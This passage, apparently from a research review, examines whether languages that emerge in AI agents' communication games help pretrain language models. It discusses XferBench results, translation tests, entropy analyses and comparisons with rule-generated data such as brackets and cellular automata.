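Ogunleye and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-EC, a version of LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions and follows instructions about images. PLAN Lab says this version used 558,000 images and no natural-language supervision. It scored 40.03 on VizWiz, a test made from questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. Ogunleye and colleagues report that this is 104.23 percent higher than the score of BLIP-2, an earlier model with 13 billion parameters, which implies that BLIP-2 scored 19.6.

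Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 is a better comparison than BLIP-2, which differs from LLaVA in many ways besides its pretraining text. Documentation for InternVL, another family of vision-language models, lists a VizWiz score of 50.0 for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5. The model trained on messages scored about 10 points lower.

The description "no natural-language supervision" also needs qualification. A model can't answer questions in English unless some part of it has learned English. Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 gets this ability from Vicuna, a language model trained on human text, and processes images with CLIP, which was trained on pictures and their captions. If LLaVA-1.5-EC keeps these components, its score reflects a great deal of training on human language as well as any training on the agents' messages.

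## Comparing emergent languages on a common benchmark

Yao and colleagues showed that messages from one kind of game can help a model learn human languages, but they did not show how other emergent languages would compare. Boldt and Mortensen built XferBench to make that comparison. It turns corpus transfer into a standard test that needs only a file of messages, so it can score languages from very different games. In language modelling, pretraining on any of the six emergent languages they tried worked better than no pretraining, but none worked as well as a human language. In a separate translation test, five of the six did worse than no pretraining in at least one setting.

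### How XferBench works

1. Start a small version of the language model GPT-2 from random weights.
2. Train it to predict the next symbol in 15 million tokens of messages, going through them five times.
3. Replace the layers that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions with new, random ones.
4. Make ten copies of the model, and train each on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia text in a different language.
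5. Measure each copy's cross-entropy on text it has not seen, and average the ten results.

The score is the average, and lower is better. The model has six layers and 65 million parameters. The ten languages are the ones Yao and colleagues used. The program repeats any corpus smaller than 15 million tokens so that every model trains for the same number of steps. The whole test takes about six hours on one graphics card.

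### The ranking

Three of the six emergent languages came from games about abstract objects. In two of these games, the listener had to pick the target from six candidates. The small version used objects with four attributes and a vocabulary of six symbols, while the large version used 12 attributes and 100 symbols. In the third game, the listener had to reconstruct the object. Two more languages came from a game by Mu and Goodman in which the speaker describes what a set of pictures has in common and the listener looks for the same concept in other pictures. One version used birds and the other used simple shapes. The sixth language came from Yao and colleagues.

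For comparison, Boldt and Mortensen pretrained models on seven human languages, two balanced-bracket corpora and random tokens. Token frequencies came from a real language in one bracket corpus and from a formula in the other. The last column converts each score into a change in perplexity.

| Pretraining corpus | Cross-entropy | Perplexity compared with no pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.18 | −22% |
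| Korean | 5.19 | −21% |
| Arabic | 5.20 | −21% |
| French | 5.22 | −19% |
| Spanish | 5.22 | −19% |
| Russian | 5.24 | −17% |
| Hindi | 5.25 | −16% |
| Large identification game | 5.30 | −12% |
| Brackets, real frequencies | 5.34 | −9% |
| Brackets, formula | 5.36 | −7% |
| Reconstruction game | 5.36 | −7% |
| Yao and colleagues' messages | 5.36 | −7% |
| Small identification game | 5.37 | −6% |
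| Concept game, birds | 5.37 | −6% |
| Concept game, shapes | 5.38 | −5% |
| No pretraining | 5.43 | 0 |
| Random tokens | 5.50 | +7% |

The language from the large identification game gave about half the benefit of Chinese. The other emergent languages gave between a fifth and a little over a quarter of that benefit, and did no better than the brackets. Pretraining on random tokens was worse than not pretraining at all. Boldt and Mortensen point out that a perfectly compositional language could also be a poor source of pretraining data. If it described objects whose attributes were all equally common, it would use its symbols equally often, as the random corpus does.

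Similarity between the human languages made little difference. Chinese prepared a model for Romanian just as well as Spanish did, and slightly better than French. This is partly explained by step 3, which discards everything the model has learned about particular words. The ranking also nearly disappears for Basque, where Yao and colleagues' messages scored 6.03, the same as French and slightly better than Spanish.

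The large identification game clearly outperformed the reconstruction game, although both had 100 symbols and the same maximum message length. Boldt and Mortensen take this as evidence that the nature of the game matters, not only surface features of the messages. But the identification agents also trained on more examples, for ten times as many passes. They learned to play well, whereas the reconstruction agents hardly ever rebuilt a whole object, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of game from the effect of success at it.

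### Does the ranking hold for translation?

Language modelling is a convenient test, but few people need a model just to predict Wikipedia. Boldt and Mortensen therefore tested the same corpora on English-to-French translation. They pretrained a Transformer with an encoder and a decoder to fill in missing stretches of text, using 100 million tokens from each source, and then fine-tuned it on translated sentences in three ways:

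- "Full" used 50 million tokens of translation data and a high learning rate, which means that each update could change the weights a lot.
- "Frozen" was the same, except that only the layers tied to the vocabulary could change.
- "Reduced" used 10 million tokens and a learning rate at least ten times lower.

The table shows chrF, where higher is better.

| Pretraining corpus | Full | Frozen | Reduced |
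|---|---|---|---|
| Human languages (range of seven) | 47.5–48.0 | 22.2–31.4 | 31.7–37.2 |
| Brackets, real frequencies | 47.5 | 10.5 | 35.0 |
| Brackets, formula | 48.2 | 12.0 | 34.3 |
| Large identification game | 47.7 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| Concept game, birds | 47.6 | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| Reconstruction game | 22.5 | 18.4 | 25.4 |
| Small identification game | 14.3 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Yao and colleagues' messages | 4.0 | 20.1 | 25.6 |
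| Concept game, shapes | 3.3 | 18.4 | 23.3 |
| No pretraining | 11.4 | 4.3 | 28.1 |
| Random tokens | 1.8 | 3.0 | 19.7 |

The reduced setting is closest to the situation that motivates this research, in which translated text is scarce. Of the six emergent languages, only the one from the large identification game improved on no pretraining there, by 2.6 points, and the other five made translation worse. Both bracket corpora, which are much easier to produce than an emergent language, improved on no pretraining by more than 6 points. All of these systems still translated badly, with BLEU scores of 4.4 for the large identification game, 3.4 for no pretraining and 6.6 for pretraining on French.

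In the full setting, the baseline without pretraining evidently failed to train properly. It scored 11.4 with 50 million tokens and 28.1 with only 10 million, and more data should not make a translator so much worse. Yao and colleagues' corpus also scored lower in the full setting, at 4.0 compared with 25.6 in the reduced one. Two emergent languages matched the human ones in the full setting, but their 36-point lead over no pretraining is less encouraging than it seems because the baseline was so weak.

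Boldt and Mortensen suspect the high learning rate. Large updates can help a model with good starting weights learn quickly, but can push one with worse starting weights into a useless solution. The results in the full setting fall into two groups, with none between 22.5 and 47.5, as one would expect if training either worked or broke down. The outputs also support this account, since the models pretrained on Yao and colleagues' messages and on the shapes game each produced the same text whatever English sentence they received. The shapes model produced a heading for an annex followed by a long string of repetitions.

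Even the successful models had trouble ending their translations. The one pretrained on French translated a short sentence correctly, then repeated an unrelated sentence until it reached the 50-token limit. This must have lowered the scores of models that otherwise translated well.

The full setting does show that pretraining on some emergent languages lets a model tolerate a high learning rate. A model without pretraining might do just as well with a lower rate and all 50 million tokens, but Boldt and Mortensen report no such test. The 36-point lead is therefore weak evidence of how much pretraining would help a team that had tuned its baseline.

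In the frozen setting, pretraining on any of the emergent languages beat no pretraining by at least 11.9 points. The middle layers stay exactly as pretraining left them while the model learns to translate, so they must have learned something reusable about combining information from different positions. The emergent languages also beat both bracket corpora, which they did not consistently do elsewhere. But the baseline's middle layers were frozen at random values, which nobody would do in practice. So although the result is good evidence that something transfers, it does little to show that the pretraining is worthwhile when the whole model can be trained.

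### What the correlation means

XferBench scores correlated with chrF at −0.75 in the full setting, −0.84 in the frozen setting and −0.79 in the reduced setting. The correlations are negative because better performance means a lower cross-entropy but a higher chrF. Boldt and Mortensen conclude that the benchmark can predict performance on more practical tasks.

XferBench and the translation test broadly agree on how the languages rank. Human languages did well on both tests and random tokens did badly on both, which is enough to produce a strong correlation across 17 conditions. But this correlation does not show that XferBench can distinguish between similar languages. Five of the emergent languages had XferBench scores between 5.36 and 5.38, but their translation scores ranged from 17.3 to 25.6 in the reduced setting and from 3.3 to 47.6 in the full one.

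A correlation also doesn't show that a language that helps on one task will help on the other. All six emergent languages did better than no pretraining on XferBench, but five of them did worse than no pretraining in the reduced translation setting, where the correlation was still −0.79. Anyone who wants to use an emergent language for translation would therefore need to test it on that task.

### Seventy-three corpora

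Six languages are too few to show which kinds of game work best. *ELCC* collects 73 corpora from seven published systems and reports XferBench scores for all of them. Of these, 28 come from referential games, 38 from navigation games, in which the speaker guides a listener to a goal, and seven from the party game Werewolf, in which players discuss whom to eliminate.

Pretraining on most of these corpora gave slightly better scores than no pretraining and much worse scores than pretraining on human languages. Navigation games produced some of the worst corpora. In the lowest-scoring corpus, the speaker mostly repeated the same two symbols, although the agents succeeded at their task more than 90 percent of the time.

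The collection also made it possible to test two attempts to improve the game. Mu and Goodman had found that agents developed more systematic languages when they described shared concepts instead of single pictures. Chaabouni and colleagues had, in 2022, trained populations of up to ten speakers and ten listeners instead of a single pair. Neither change noticeably affected XferBench scores. Evidently, a language can become easier for researchers to interpret without becoming more useful for pretraining.

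Corpus size complicates these comparisons. The median corpus has 110,000 tokens and only ten distinct symbols. XferBench repeats such a corpus about 136 times to reach 15 million tokens, then trains the model on the result five times, so each message is used roughly 680 times. A low score may therefore reflect too small a corpus rather than a bad game. More messages from the same speaker might help, but they would still use only ten symbols.

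### Two corpora from the same researchers

The best score in the collection belongs to a corpus by Yao and colleagues, which is puzzling at first, because their messages were unremarkable in the original XferBench comparison. The explanation is that these are different corpora. The 2024 comparison used messages about Conceptual Captions. The 2025 paper *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* used messages about COCO photographs, the corpus that had done so well in the collection. Both papers label the corpus "Yao+". *ELCC* gives these figures for the two:

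| | Conceptual Captions | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 42,977,805 | 1,241,745 |
| Messages | 2,865,187 | 82,783 |
| Distinct messages | 309,405 | 82,783 |
| Distinct symbols | 391 | 902 |
| Unigram entropy | 1.40 bits | 6.60 bits |

Every message in the smaller corpus is different, whereas each distinct message in the larger corpus appears nine times on average. An entropy of 1.40 bits also means that a single symbol makes up at least 38 percent of the tokens. That symbol is probably the end symbol, which pads short messages to the full length of 15.

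The benefit was much smaller in XferBench, where perplexity fell by about 7 percent, than in Yao and colleagues' own experiments, where it fell by about 25 percent. They described a speaker that used about 2,500 symbols, but the released Conceptual Captions corpus contains only 391, so the released messages may not be the ones behind their main results. This may help explain the gap. The two studies also trained and tuned their models differently, which could account for some of it.

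### Searching for a better language

Most researchers choose a vocabulary size or message length by habit. In the 2025 paper, Boldt and Mortensen instead searched for the settings that gave the best XferBench score. They used a simple identification game about abstract objects and varied ten settings at once. Testing every combination of three values per setting would have taken 59,049 trials, so they used an automatic search. After each trial, it divides the combinations tried so far into good and bad groups, then picks a new combination that is much more typical of the good group than of the bad one.

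To save time, the trials measured cross-entropy on Danish alone. In earlier results, the Danish score explained more than 95 percent of the variation in the full score. The four main searches took 1,171 trials and about 1,300 hours on graphics cards. The first two used even shorter versions of the test to rule out bad settings.

| Setting | Range searched | Best trial | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
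| Vocabulary | 10–30,000 | 9,721 | 10,000 |
| Maximum message length | 1–40 | 16 | 20 |
| Distractors | 1–127 | 23 | none given |
| Attributes per object | 3–20 | 11 | 12 or more |
| Values per attribute | 3–10 | 6 | 6 |
| Size of hidden state | 8–512 | 256 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.0005–0.05 | 0.0018 | tune for each game |

Vocabulary size showed the clearest trend. The best speakers had roughly 10,000 symbols available and used about 1,000 of them. Only one of the systems in the earlier collection produced corpora with more than 70 distinct symbols. The researchers also recommend bigger networks, training until accuracy stops improving rather than until it passes a threshold, and more varied objects. Twelve attributes with six values each, for example, give about 2 billion possible objects.

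The figure of 23 distractors deserves less weight. The researchers never narrowed the range for this setting in the earlier searches and fixed it before the last one, which suggests that it made little difference. The learning rate mattered most, but no single value suited every game. In a later experiment with a shortened test, replacing the agents' GRUs with LSTMs, another type of recurrent network, improved the scores considerably.

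The researchers then took the three best languages, generated new messages from each speaker and ran the full ten-language test three times. All three languages beat every earlier emergent language tested, including the COCO corpus. They also beat Hindi but scored well below Mandarin, French and Arabic. Because these scores come from new runs on all ten languages, they are unlikely to reflect only lucky trials.

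"Most human-like" in the paper's title means having the best XferBench score. By other standards, these languages are less human-like. Human languages have a few very common words and many rare ones, whereas in the agents' languages many symbols are about equally common, and frequency then drops sharply to almost zero. The researchers think this is because the objects were drawn evenly from all the possibilities.

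The agents also described abstract objects rather than pictures, and a programming mistake changed how those objects were encoded. The speaker should have received each attribute as a set of yes-or-no inputs, one for each possible value. Instead, it received a single number, as if value 4 were twice value 2. The agents still played well. Apparently, agents don't need to see photographs to produce a corpus that transfers well by this measure.

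### Why Hindi scores badly

Outscoring Hindi is less significant than outscoring a human language would normally be, because XferBench's way of dividing human text into tokens put Hindi at a disadvantage. The benchmark uses byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pairs until it has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. A single Hindi character is stored as several bytes.

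To see how much this mattered, Boldt and Mortensen encoded the same text in three languages.

| Language | Tokens when starting from bytes | Tokens when starting from characters |
|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 470,000 | 950,000 |
| French | 900,000 | 900,000 |
| Hindi | 2,100,000 | 840,000 |

When tokenization starts from bytes, Hindi needs more than twice as many tokens as French to express the same content. XferBench gives every language 15 million tokens, so the Hindi model learns from less than half as much content as the French model. When tokenization started from characters instead, the three languages had almost identical XferBench scores.

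But the change lowered Mandarin and French to about Hindi's level instead of raising Hindi to theirs, and one run in three failed badly. This follow-up was informal, but it suggests that the encoding affects the whole ranking of human languages. Mandarin, which scored best, also has the most content per token. The agents' languages therefore beat an inefficiently encoded Hindi corpus, which is little evidence of how they compare with Hindi itself.

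### What a file of messages leaves out

XferBench scores a corpus without using what its messages refer to, so it can compare a game about birds with one based on Werewolf. For the same reason, a meaningless corpus with useful patterns can outscore a meaningful one.

*EmCom-Diffusion* (Omoto and Taniguchi, 2026) measures the missing part. It retrains a network that generates pictures from English descriptions to generate them from the agents' messages, then compares each generated picture with the one the speaker saw. On a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1, pictures generated from eight-symbol messages averaged 0.25, compared with 0.02 for random symbols and 0.44 for human captions. The messages therefore scored about halfway between random symbols and captions, even though the network had already learned English and had to learn the agents' language from scratch.

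The study compares this measure with four others, but not with XferBench. Scoring the same languages on both would show whether messages that convey more about a picture also make better pretraining data.

### Would the benefit survive in larger models?

Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that 65 million parameters and 15 million tokens are very small by current standards. Scaling up the benchmark would make it slower and restrict it to languages with plenty of text, which are not the languages that most need help.

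*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the general idea on much larger models, using a different kind of artificial data generated from grids of cells. A small random network repeatedly updates each cell according to its neighbours, and the language model learns to predict how the grid will change. Models with 400 million to 3 billion parameters trained first on 164 million tokens of this data, then on ordinary text. For the largest model, which then trained on 98 billion tokens of web text, the artificial data lowered perplexity by about 6 percent compared with training on the text alone. It also worked better as a first stage than ten times as much ordinary text.

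In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of artificial data on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They focused on a bracket language in which different pairs of brackets can overlap. In 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text, it raised the average score on ten standard tests by at least 0.6 points. Starting with ordinary text instead made almost no difference, so the extra training steps can't explain the gain. For a 3-billion-parameter model, starting with the brackets reduced the later training needed by at least 21 billion tokens.

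These results make it more plausible that emergent languages could help large models too, but neither study tested one. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that the brackets helped by teaching something like grammar. Models gained only from artificial data that made them better at retrieving information from much earlier in a text, such as a list of nouns they had to repeat.

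Most emergent corpora seem poorly suited to teaching a model to use distant context. A typical message has 10 or 15 symbols, and the next one describes an unrelated object, so a model gains little by looking far back. The Werewolf corpora might be an exception, since a single game can run to 7,000 symbols. But XferBench could hardly detect any benefit from that length, because its model reads only 256 tokens at a time.

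## Where the benefit comes from

Training on grids of cells or overlapping brackets can prepare a large model for human text, although neither involves communication, so it is unclear what a referential game adds. The four main explanations for the gains from emergent languages make different predictions.

| Explanation | Why messages would help | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in images | Messages reflect regularities in the visible world | Messages about photographs transfer better than messages about noise or abstract objects |
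| Pressure to communicate | Training for success makes messages more like language | Better players produce more useful corpora, and messages beat rule-generated data |
| Sequence statistics | The model practises using token frequencies and links between tokens | Music, code or brackets also help, and scrambling them removes the benefit |
| Easier optimisation | Pretraining leaves the weights in a range where later training runs smoothly | Generic changes to the weights, such as rescaling them, help just as much |

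More than one of these explanations can be true, since communicating about images might be one way to produce useful statistics. The evidence is strongest that the benefit comes from sequence statistics. Success at the game seems to matter partly because it changes those statistics, and a game without images can also produce a corpus that helps with language modelling.

### Predicting transfer from the game

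Pretraining and fine-tuning a model for every emergent language is slow, so Yao and colleagues looked for a faster measure to predict the result. They trained 20 pairs of agents, using five combinations of vocabulary size and maximum message length, and saved each speaker at ten points during training. For each of the 200 saved speakers, or checkpoints, they measured topographic similarity and game accuracy on new images. They also briefly trained a model to translate the speaker's messages into English captions of the same images. They scored the translations with ROUGE-L, which depends on the longest series of words that the translation and the human caption share in the same order.

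The table shows how well each measure predicted performance in modelling Hebrew and Romanian after pretraining on the speaker's messages. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction.

| Measure | Hebrew | Romanian |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of translation into captions | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Game accuracy | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.003 | 0.03 |

The translation result seems to support grounding, because a model can translate a message into a caption only if the message conveys something about the picture. But accuracy and translation scores both rise during training, so these correlations partly reflect how long each speaker had trained. The 200 checkpoints also come from only 20 runs, so they are much weaker evidence than 200 separate languages would be.

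The translation score also failed to predict transfer in one comparison. After 1,000 training steps, both the score and game accuracy were higher for languages with 4,035 available symbols than for those with 10,000, but the languages with 10,000 transferred better.

Another weakness of accuracy is that it depends on the listener. In one set of runs, transfer was already close to its best after about 300 steps, when the agents were picking the right image only about half the time. Only the speaker writes the corpus, so its messages can be useful before the listener has learned to read them.

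The near-zero correlation for topographic similarity is partly due to a narrow range of scores. Nearly all the languages scored below 0.1, so the experiment can't show how a language that scored 0.8 would transfer. There is also a more basic reason to expect this measure to fail, which has to do with what a language model can learn from a corpus of messages.

### Unigram entropy

Unigram entropy measures how varied the tokens in a corpus are, without regard to their order. If token x makes up a share p(x) of the corpus, the entropy in bits is

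H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a corpus consists of the tokens a, a, a, a, b, b, c and d. Their shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits. If all four tokens were equally common, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four tokens. If the corpus contained only a, it would be 0.

*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* tested how entropy relates to transfer in 411 games with randomly chosen settings. Entropy correlated at −0.57 with the XferBench score, where lower is better, so languages with more varied tokens tended to transfer better. Success at the game correlated at −0.40 with the score. Squaring these correlations shows that entropy accounts for about 32 percent of the variation in scores and success for about 16 percent.

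Entropy and success were also correlated, at 0.57. The three correlations imply that success and transfer would correlate at only about −0.11 among games with the same entropy, while entropy and transfer would still correlate at about −0.45 among equally successful games. This calculation assumes roughly linear relationships and can't establish causes, but it suggests that successful agents produce better corpora largely because they use more varied symbols, or because the same settings improve both.

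Low entropy seems to limit how well a corpus can transfer. If one symbol fills most of the corpus, the model can predict most tokens without learning much. Human languages fit this pattern too. The Hindi corpus had the worst score among them and an entropy of about 7 bits, compared with about 11 for the others.

But high entropy doesn't guarantee good transfer. Tokens drawn evenly at random have the highest entropy possible for their vocabulary, and pretraining on them is worse than no pretraining. The researchers also ran a search that selected games for entropy instead of XferBench score, because entropy takes seconds to calculate and the benchmark takes much longer. The resulting languages did about as well as Yao and colleagues' COCO corpus, but clearly worse than the languages from the direct search. The researchers therefore suggest using entropy to discard unpromising games early,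 then running the benchmark on the rest.

### Why a perfectly regular code can look random

In the systematic code for the four coloured shapes, the first symbol gives the colour and the second gives the shape, so a red circle is aa and a blue square is bb. If all four pictures are equally common, so are the four messages. Each symbol is then equally likely to be a or b, and knowing the first doesn't help predict the second.

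Apart from the message boundaries, this corpus is indistinguishable from a record of coin tosses. Even an ideal language model would have 1 bit of uncertainty per symbol, because knowing that an object is red gives no information about its shape. The same is true with more attributes. Boldt and Mortensen point out that if every combination of attribute values is equally common, a perfectly compositional language has the same token frequencies as random text. If the code used a separate set of words for each attribute, the model could learn which set comes next, but it still couldn't predict which word from that set would appear.

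All 24 codes that give each picture its own message produce this same pretraining corpus, because each uses aa, ab, ba and bb equally often. Some of these codes have a topographic similarity of 1 and others −0.5, but topographic similarity describes how messages relate to objects, and a language model trained only on the messages has no access to that relationship.

The corpus becomes more informative when color and shape are correlated. If three quarters of red objects are circles and three quarters of blue objects are squares, then in the systematic code a is followed by another a 75 percent of the time, and a good model's uncertainty about the second symbol falls from 1 bit to 0.81. The code hasn't changed, and neither has the unigram entropy, since a and b are still equally common overall. Unigram entropy therefore doesn't measure this dependency, which a language model could learn to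 use.

The best XferBench languages described abstract objects whose attributes were all equally common. This may seem puzzling, but the agents didn't develop anything like a perfectly regular code. The winning game had 11 attributes with six values each, which a regular code could describe with 66 words, 11 to a message. The best speakers used about 1,000 symbols, and messages in the winning game were 16 symbols long.

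Such messages must be highly redundant. Choosing among 6¹¹ equally likely objects takes 28.4 bits. If the speaker always describes an object in the same way, a 16-symbol message can carry no more than that, or at most 1.8 bits per symbol. Symbols chosen independently and with equal frequency from a vocabulary of a thousand would carry about 10 bits each. The symbols in a message must therefore depend heavily on one another, and a model can learn to find those dependencies.

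### Music, code and brackets

If the benefit comes from dependencies between tokens, sequences that don't come from a game should help too. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, tested this with LSTMs. They trained each network to predict one kind of sequence, then froze its recurrent layers and let it learn only new word vectors for Spanish. The frozen layers relate words to one another, so the network had to model Spanish using whatever relations it had learned from the earlier data.

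| First training corpus | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words, with Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested brackets | 171 |
| Overlapping brackets | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
| Human languages other than Spanish | 61–118 |
| Spanish | 52 |

Realistic word frequencies alone barely helped, cutting perplexity by 4 percent compared with words that were all equally common. The piano corpus helped far more, although it had only 310 different tokens and was less than a quarter as long as the random corpora. The Java corpus was even smaller, and the researchers had removed the programmers' comments so that it wouldn't contain ordinary English.

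The "brackets" in this study were numbers that each appeared twice, once to open a pair and once to close it. In the nested corpus, pairs closed in reverse order, as in 5 8 8 5. In the overlapping corpus, they could cross, as in 5 8 5 8. The overlapping corpus differed from the random corpus with Spanish frequencies mainly because the program wrote each number a second time, at a distance typical of related words in a Spanish sentence. This change reduced perplexity by 65 percent.

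Nesting made no difference, so the network apparently benefited from learning to look back for a matching token rather than from learning a hierarchy. A speaker's messages also contain repeated and related symbols, which could help for the same reason. However, the study didn't test emergent languages, and it froze most of the network, which exaggerates how much the initial training matters in practice.

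### Newer rule-generated data

Later studies trained Transformers without freezing them. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared several artificial languages as preparation for English. The models had 160 million parameters and trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Overlapping brackets worked best, followed by nested ones. Sequences whose second half copied the first, such as 123123, didn't help, and random strings made the model worse than one with no preparation.

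Overlapping brackets helped most at about 30 million tokens, and too much artificial data eventually harmed the model's English. With a well-chosen amount, a 1-billion-parameter model reached its usual final loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total instead of 1.63 billion, or 33 percent fewer.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether simple statistics alone could explain the benefit. They generated imitations of the overlapping brackets that preserved the frequencies of single tokens, pairs or triples, but not the rule that every bracket must close. The more detailed imitations worked better, but none worked as well as the original. A model therefore gains from local patterns, and more from a rule that links distant tokens. The results also count against unigram entropy as an explanation, since the single-token imitation helped less than the real brackets despite having practically the same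 entropy.

Even simpler tasks can help. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort lists, remove duplicates from them or combine two lists into one. After a warm-up on only 2.1 million tokens of this data, a model reached its usual loss on web text with 55 percent of the usual text. It needed 67 percent of the usual data for code, and 86 percent for mathematics after a somewhat longer warm-up.

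The best artificial data also depends on what the model will learn afterwards. Lee and colleagues, who generated data from grids of cells, used file compression to measure how complicated each sequence was. Sequences that compressed poorly gave the best preparation for web text, which is itself hard to compress. More predictable ones were better for computer code, which compresses well. With a model of 1.6 billion parameters, the final perplexities on web text were as follows:

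| First stage | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| None | 14.66 |
| Other web text | 14.69 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 |
| Grids of cells | 13.82 |

On code, the grids barely beat the brackets, with a perplexity of 1.84 against 1.85. Brackets resemble code more than they resemble ordinary prose, so both results fit an explanation based on sequence statistics, in which artificial data helps most when it trains the skills the final task needs.

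### Emergent messages compared with brackets

Emergent languages have done better than corpora of nested brackets on some tests and worse on others. The table combines results from Boldt and Mortensen's experiments, which compared six emergent languages with two such corpora, and from the small captioning experiment by Yao and colleagues.

| Test | Emergent messages | Nested brackets | No pretraining |
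|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling ten languages (cross-entropy, lower is better) | 5.30–5.38 | 5.34–5.36 | 5.43 |
| Translation with little data (chrF) | 17.3–30.7 | 34.3–35.0 | 28.1 |
| Translation with the middle layers frozen (chrF) | 16.2–24.7 | 10.5–12.0 | 4.3 |
| Captioning (CIDEr) | 62.5 | 59.5 | 60.9 |

The messages did better in Yao and colleagues' own language-modelling experiments, where they matched or beat nested brackets in nearly every case. The exceptions were Basque and Finnish, where brackets were better once the pretraining corpora exceeded 15 million tokens. This is a respectable result, because the brackets had the word frequencies of real Spanish, while the agents had no human text to draw on.

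The two translation tests gave opposite results. Training on messages evidently makes a model's middle layers more useful if those layers are then frozen, but training on brackets is better preparation when the whole model can keep learning. If communication gave messages a general advantage over rule-generated data, messages should have done better in both tests.

*Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* gives a different argument that communication matters. It compares emergent languages with four families of rule-generated languages, including nested and overlapping brackets. For a given XferBench score, emergent and human languages tended to have nearly the lowest entropy of any corpus tested, while rule-generated languages often had more entropy than their scores seemed to require. Neither the game nor the benchmark directly rewards low entropy, so the researchers conclude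 that emergent languages are not just another kind of synthetic data.

This similarity to human language is interesting, but it doesn't make the messages more useful. Someone who only wants a better language model can judge the messages by the score alone. Extra entropy does no harm in pretraining, and the rule-generated languages had a default vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which tends to raise entropy.

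There are now stronger alternatives to agents' messages than the ones tested in these comparisons. Hu and colleagues found that overlapping brackets worked better than nested ones, and Lee and colleagues' grids outperformed nested brackets on web text. Neither study included emergent languages. Rule-generated data is also easier to produce. An ordinary processor can generate the whole dataset of grids within minutes, whereas a speaker agent has to learn the game before it can produce any messages.

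### Is it only a better starting point?

Pretraining helps by changing the weights from which later training starts. The benefit could come from specific skills stored in those weights or from something more generic, such as their average size. Badly scaled weights can make a network slow or unstable to train, and almost any sensible pretraining might correct the scale.

Training on random tokens made models worse in XferBench and in Hu and colleagues' experiments, even though it updates a network's weights as much as training on any other corpus. These results are evidence against the most generic version of this explanation, which is that weight updates help whatever the data.

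Jiang and colleagues tested the idea more directly by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, which keeps their sizes but destroys their arrangement. Most of the benefit disappeared. Adding small amounts of random noise to the weights also hurt performance. The pretrained models focused their attention sharply on a few earlier tokens, but training other models to focus sharply did not reproduce the gains. These tests used very small Transformers on tasks such as sorting and addition, so they don't rule out a larger role for generic effects in language modelling.

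In larger models, Lee and colleagues found that pretraining on their grids worked better than setting the initial weights to imitate simple statistics of a trained network. When they reset parts of the pretrained model, resetting the attention layers did the most damage. Hu and colleagues also studied attention, identifying the half of a model's attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After the model had learned English, keeping only those heads preserved its performance much better than keeping a random half, so the model was apparently still using what it had learned from the brackets.

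The studies disagree about which layers hold the useful knowledge. Jiang and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, were more useful for natural language than the attention layers. Lee and colleagues found that performance on web text was slightly worse when they kept the feed-forward layers. The results may differ because different kinds of artificial data teach different things.

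A temporary head start should also disappear with enough training. For Lee and colleagues' largest model, the improvement in perplexity lasted through 98 billion tokens of text. Nomura (2026), in *Listen and Chant Before You Read*, found a lasting benefit in tiny Transformers trained on piano music, then poetry, then Wikipedia. Models with about 400,000 parameters still had 5.5 percent lower perplexity when they stopped improving. But the poetry was in English, so this lead can't all have come from music.

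Optimisation may well matter more for emergent messages, which none of these tests used. In Boldt and Mortensen's translation experiment, some models pretrained on messages failed completely at a high learning rate but worked at a lower one. Boldt and Mortensen conclude that a corpus's score depends both on how well it prepares a model to adapt and on how closely it resembles human language. Shuffling the weights of a model pretrained on messages would be an easy way to separate these two effects.

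### Do the images matter?

Photographs may have helped with language modelling mainly by making the game easier to learn. Messages about photographs transferred better than messages from games about random inputs, which is the best evidence that grounding helps with this task. But two of the three games with random inputs failed, and the successful one produced a language nearly as useful as the one about photographs.

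The XferBench results also suggest that the benefit doesn't depend on images. The best languages came from lists of attributes and outscored all the languages about photographs that the researchers tested. In the original comparison, Boldt and Mortensen found that richer inputs alone gave no advantage. Messages about photographs and birds did no better than messages from a small game about abstract objects.

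These comparisons are not entirely fair to image-based games, because the games also differed in vocabulary, message length and training. The search tuned the abstract game over more than a thousand trials, while the photographic games had no comparable tuning. Even so, Yao and colleagues' COCO corpus came closer to the winners than most other emergent languages did. Their Conceptual Captions corpus also described photographs, but it had much lower entropy and scored much worse. So using photographs doesn't ensure a good corpus, and message statistics can vary greatly between two games of the same kind.

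Images could still be useful because some features of real scenes tend to occur together. Bananas are usually yellow, and boats are usually on water. A speaker that mentions both parts of such a pair gives a language model something to predict, as in the example where most red objects were circles. But a programmer could build the same correlations into a list of attributes. To find out whether photographs add anything more, researchers would need to compare games that use photographs with games that use attribute lists, keeping the same vocabulary and message length and similar correlations.

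Captioning is different because the model has to connect its output to a picture. Pretraining on brackets can't teach that connection, and in Yao and colleagues' small experiment, only models pretrained on intact messages did better than models with no pretraining. The gain was 1.6 CIDEr points, slightly more than the standard deviation of 1.4 among the models pretrained on messages.

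## Combining the game with human language

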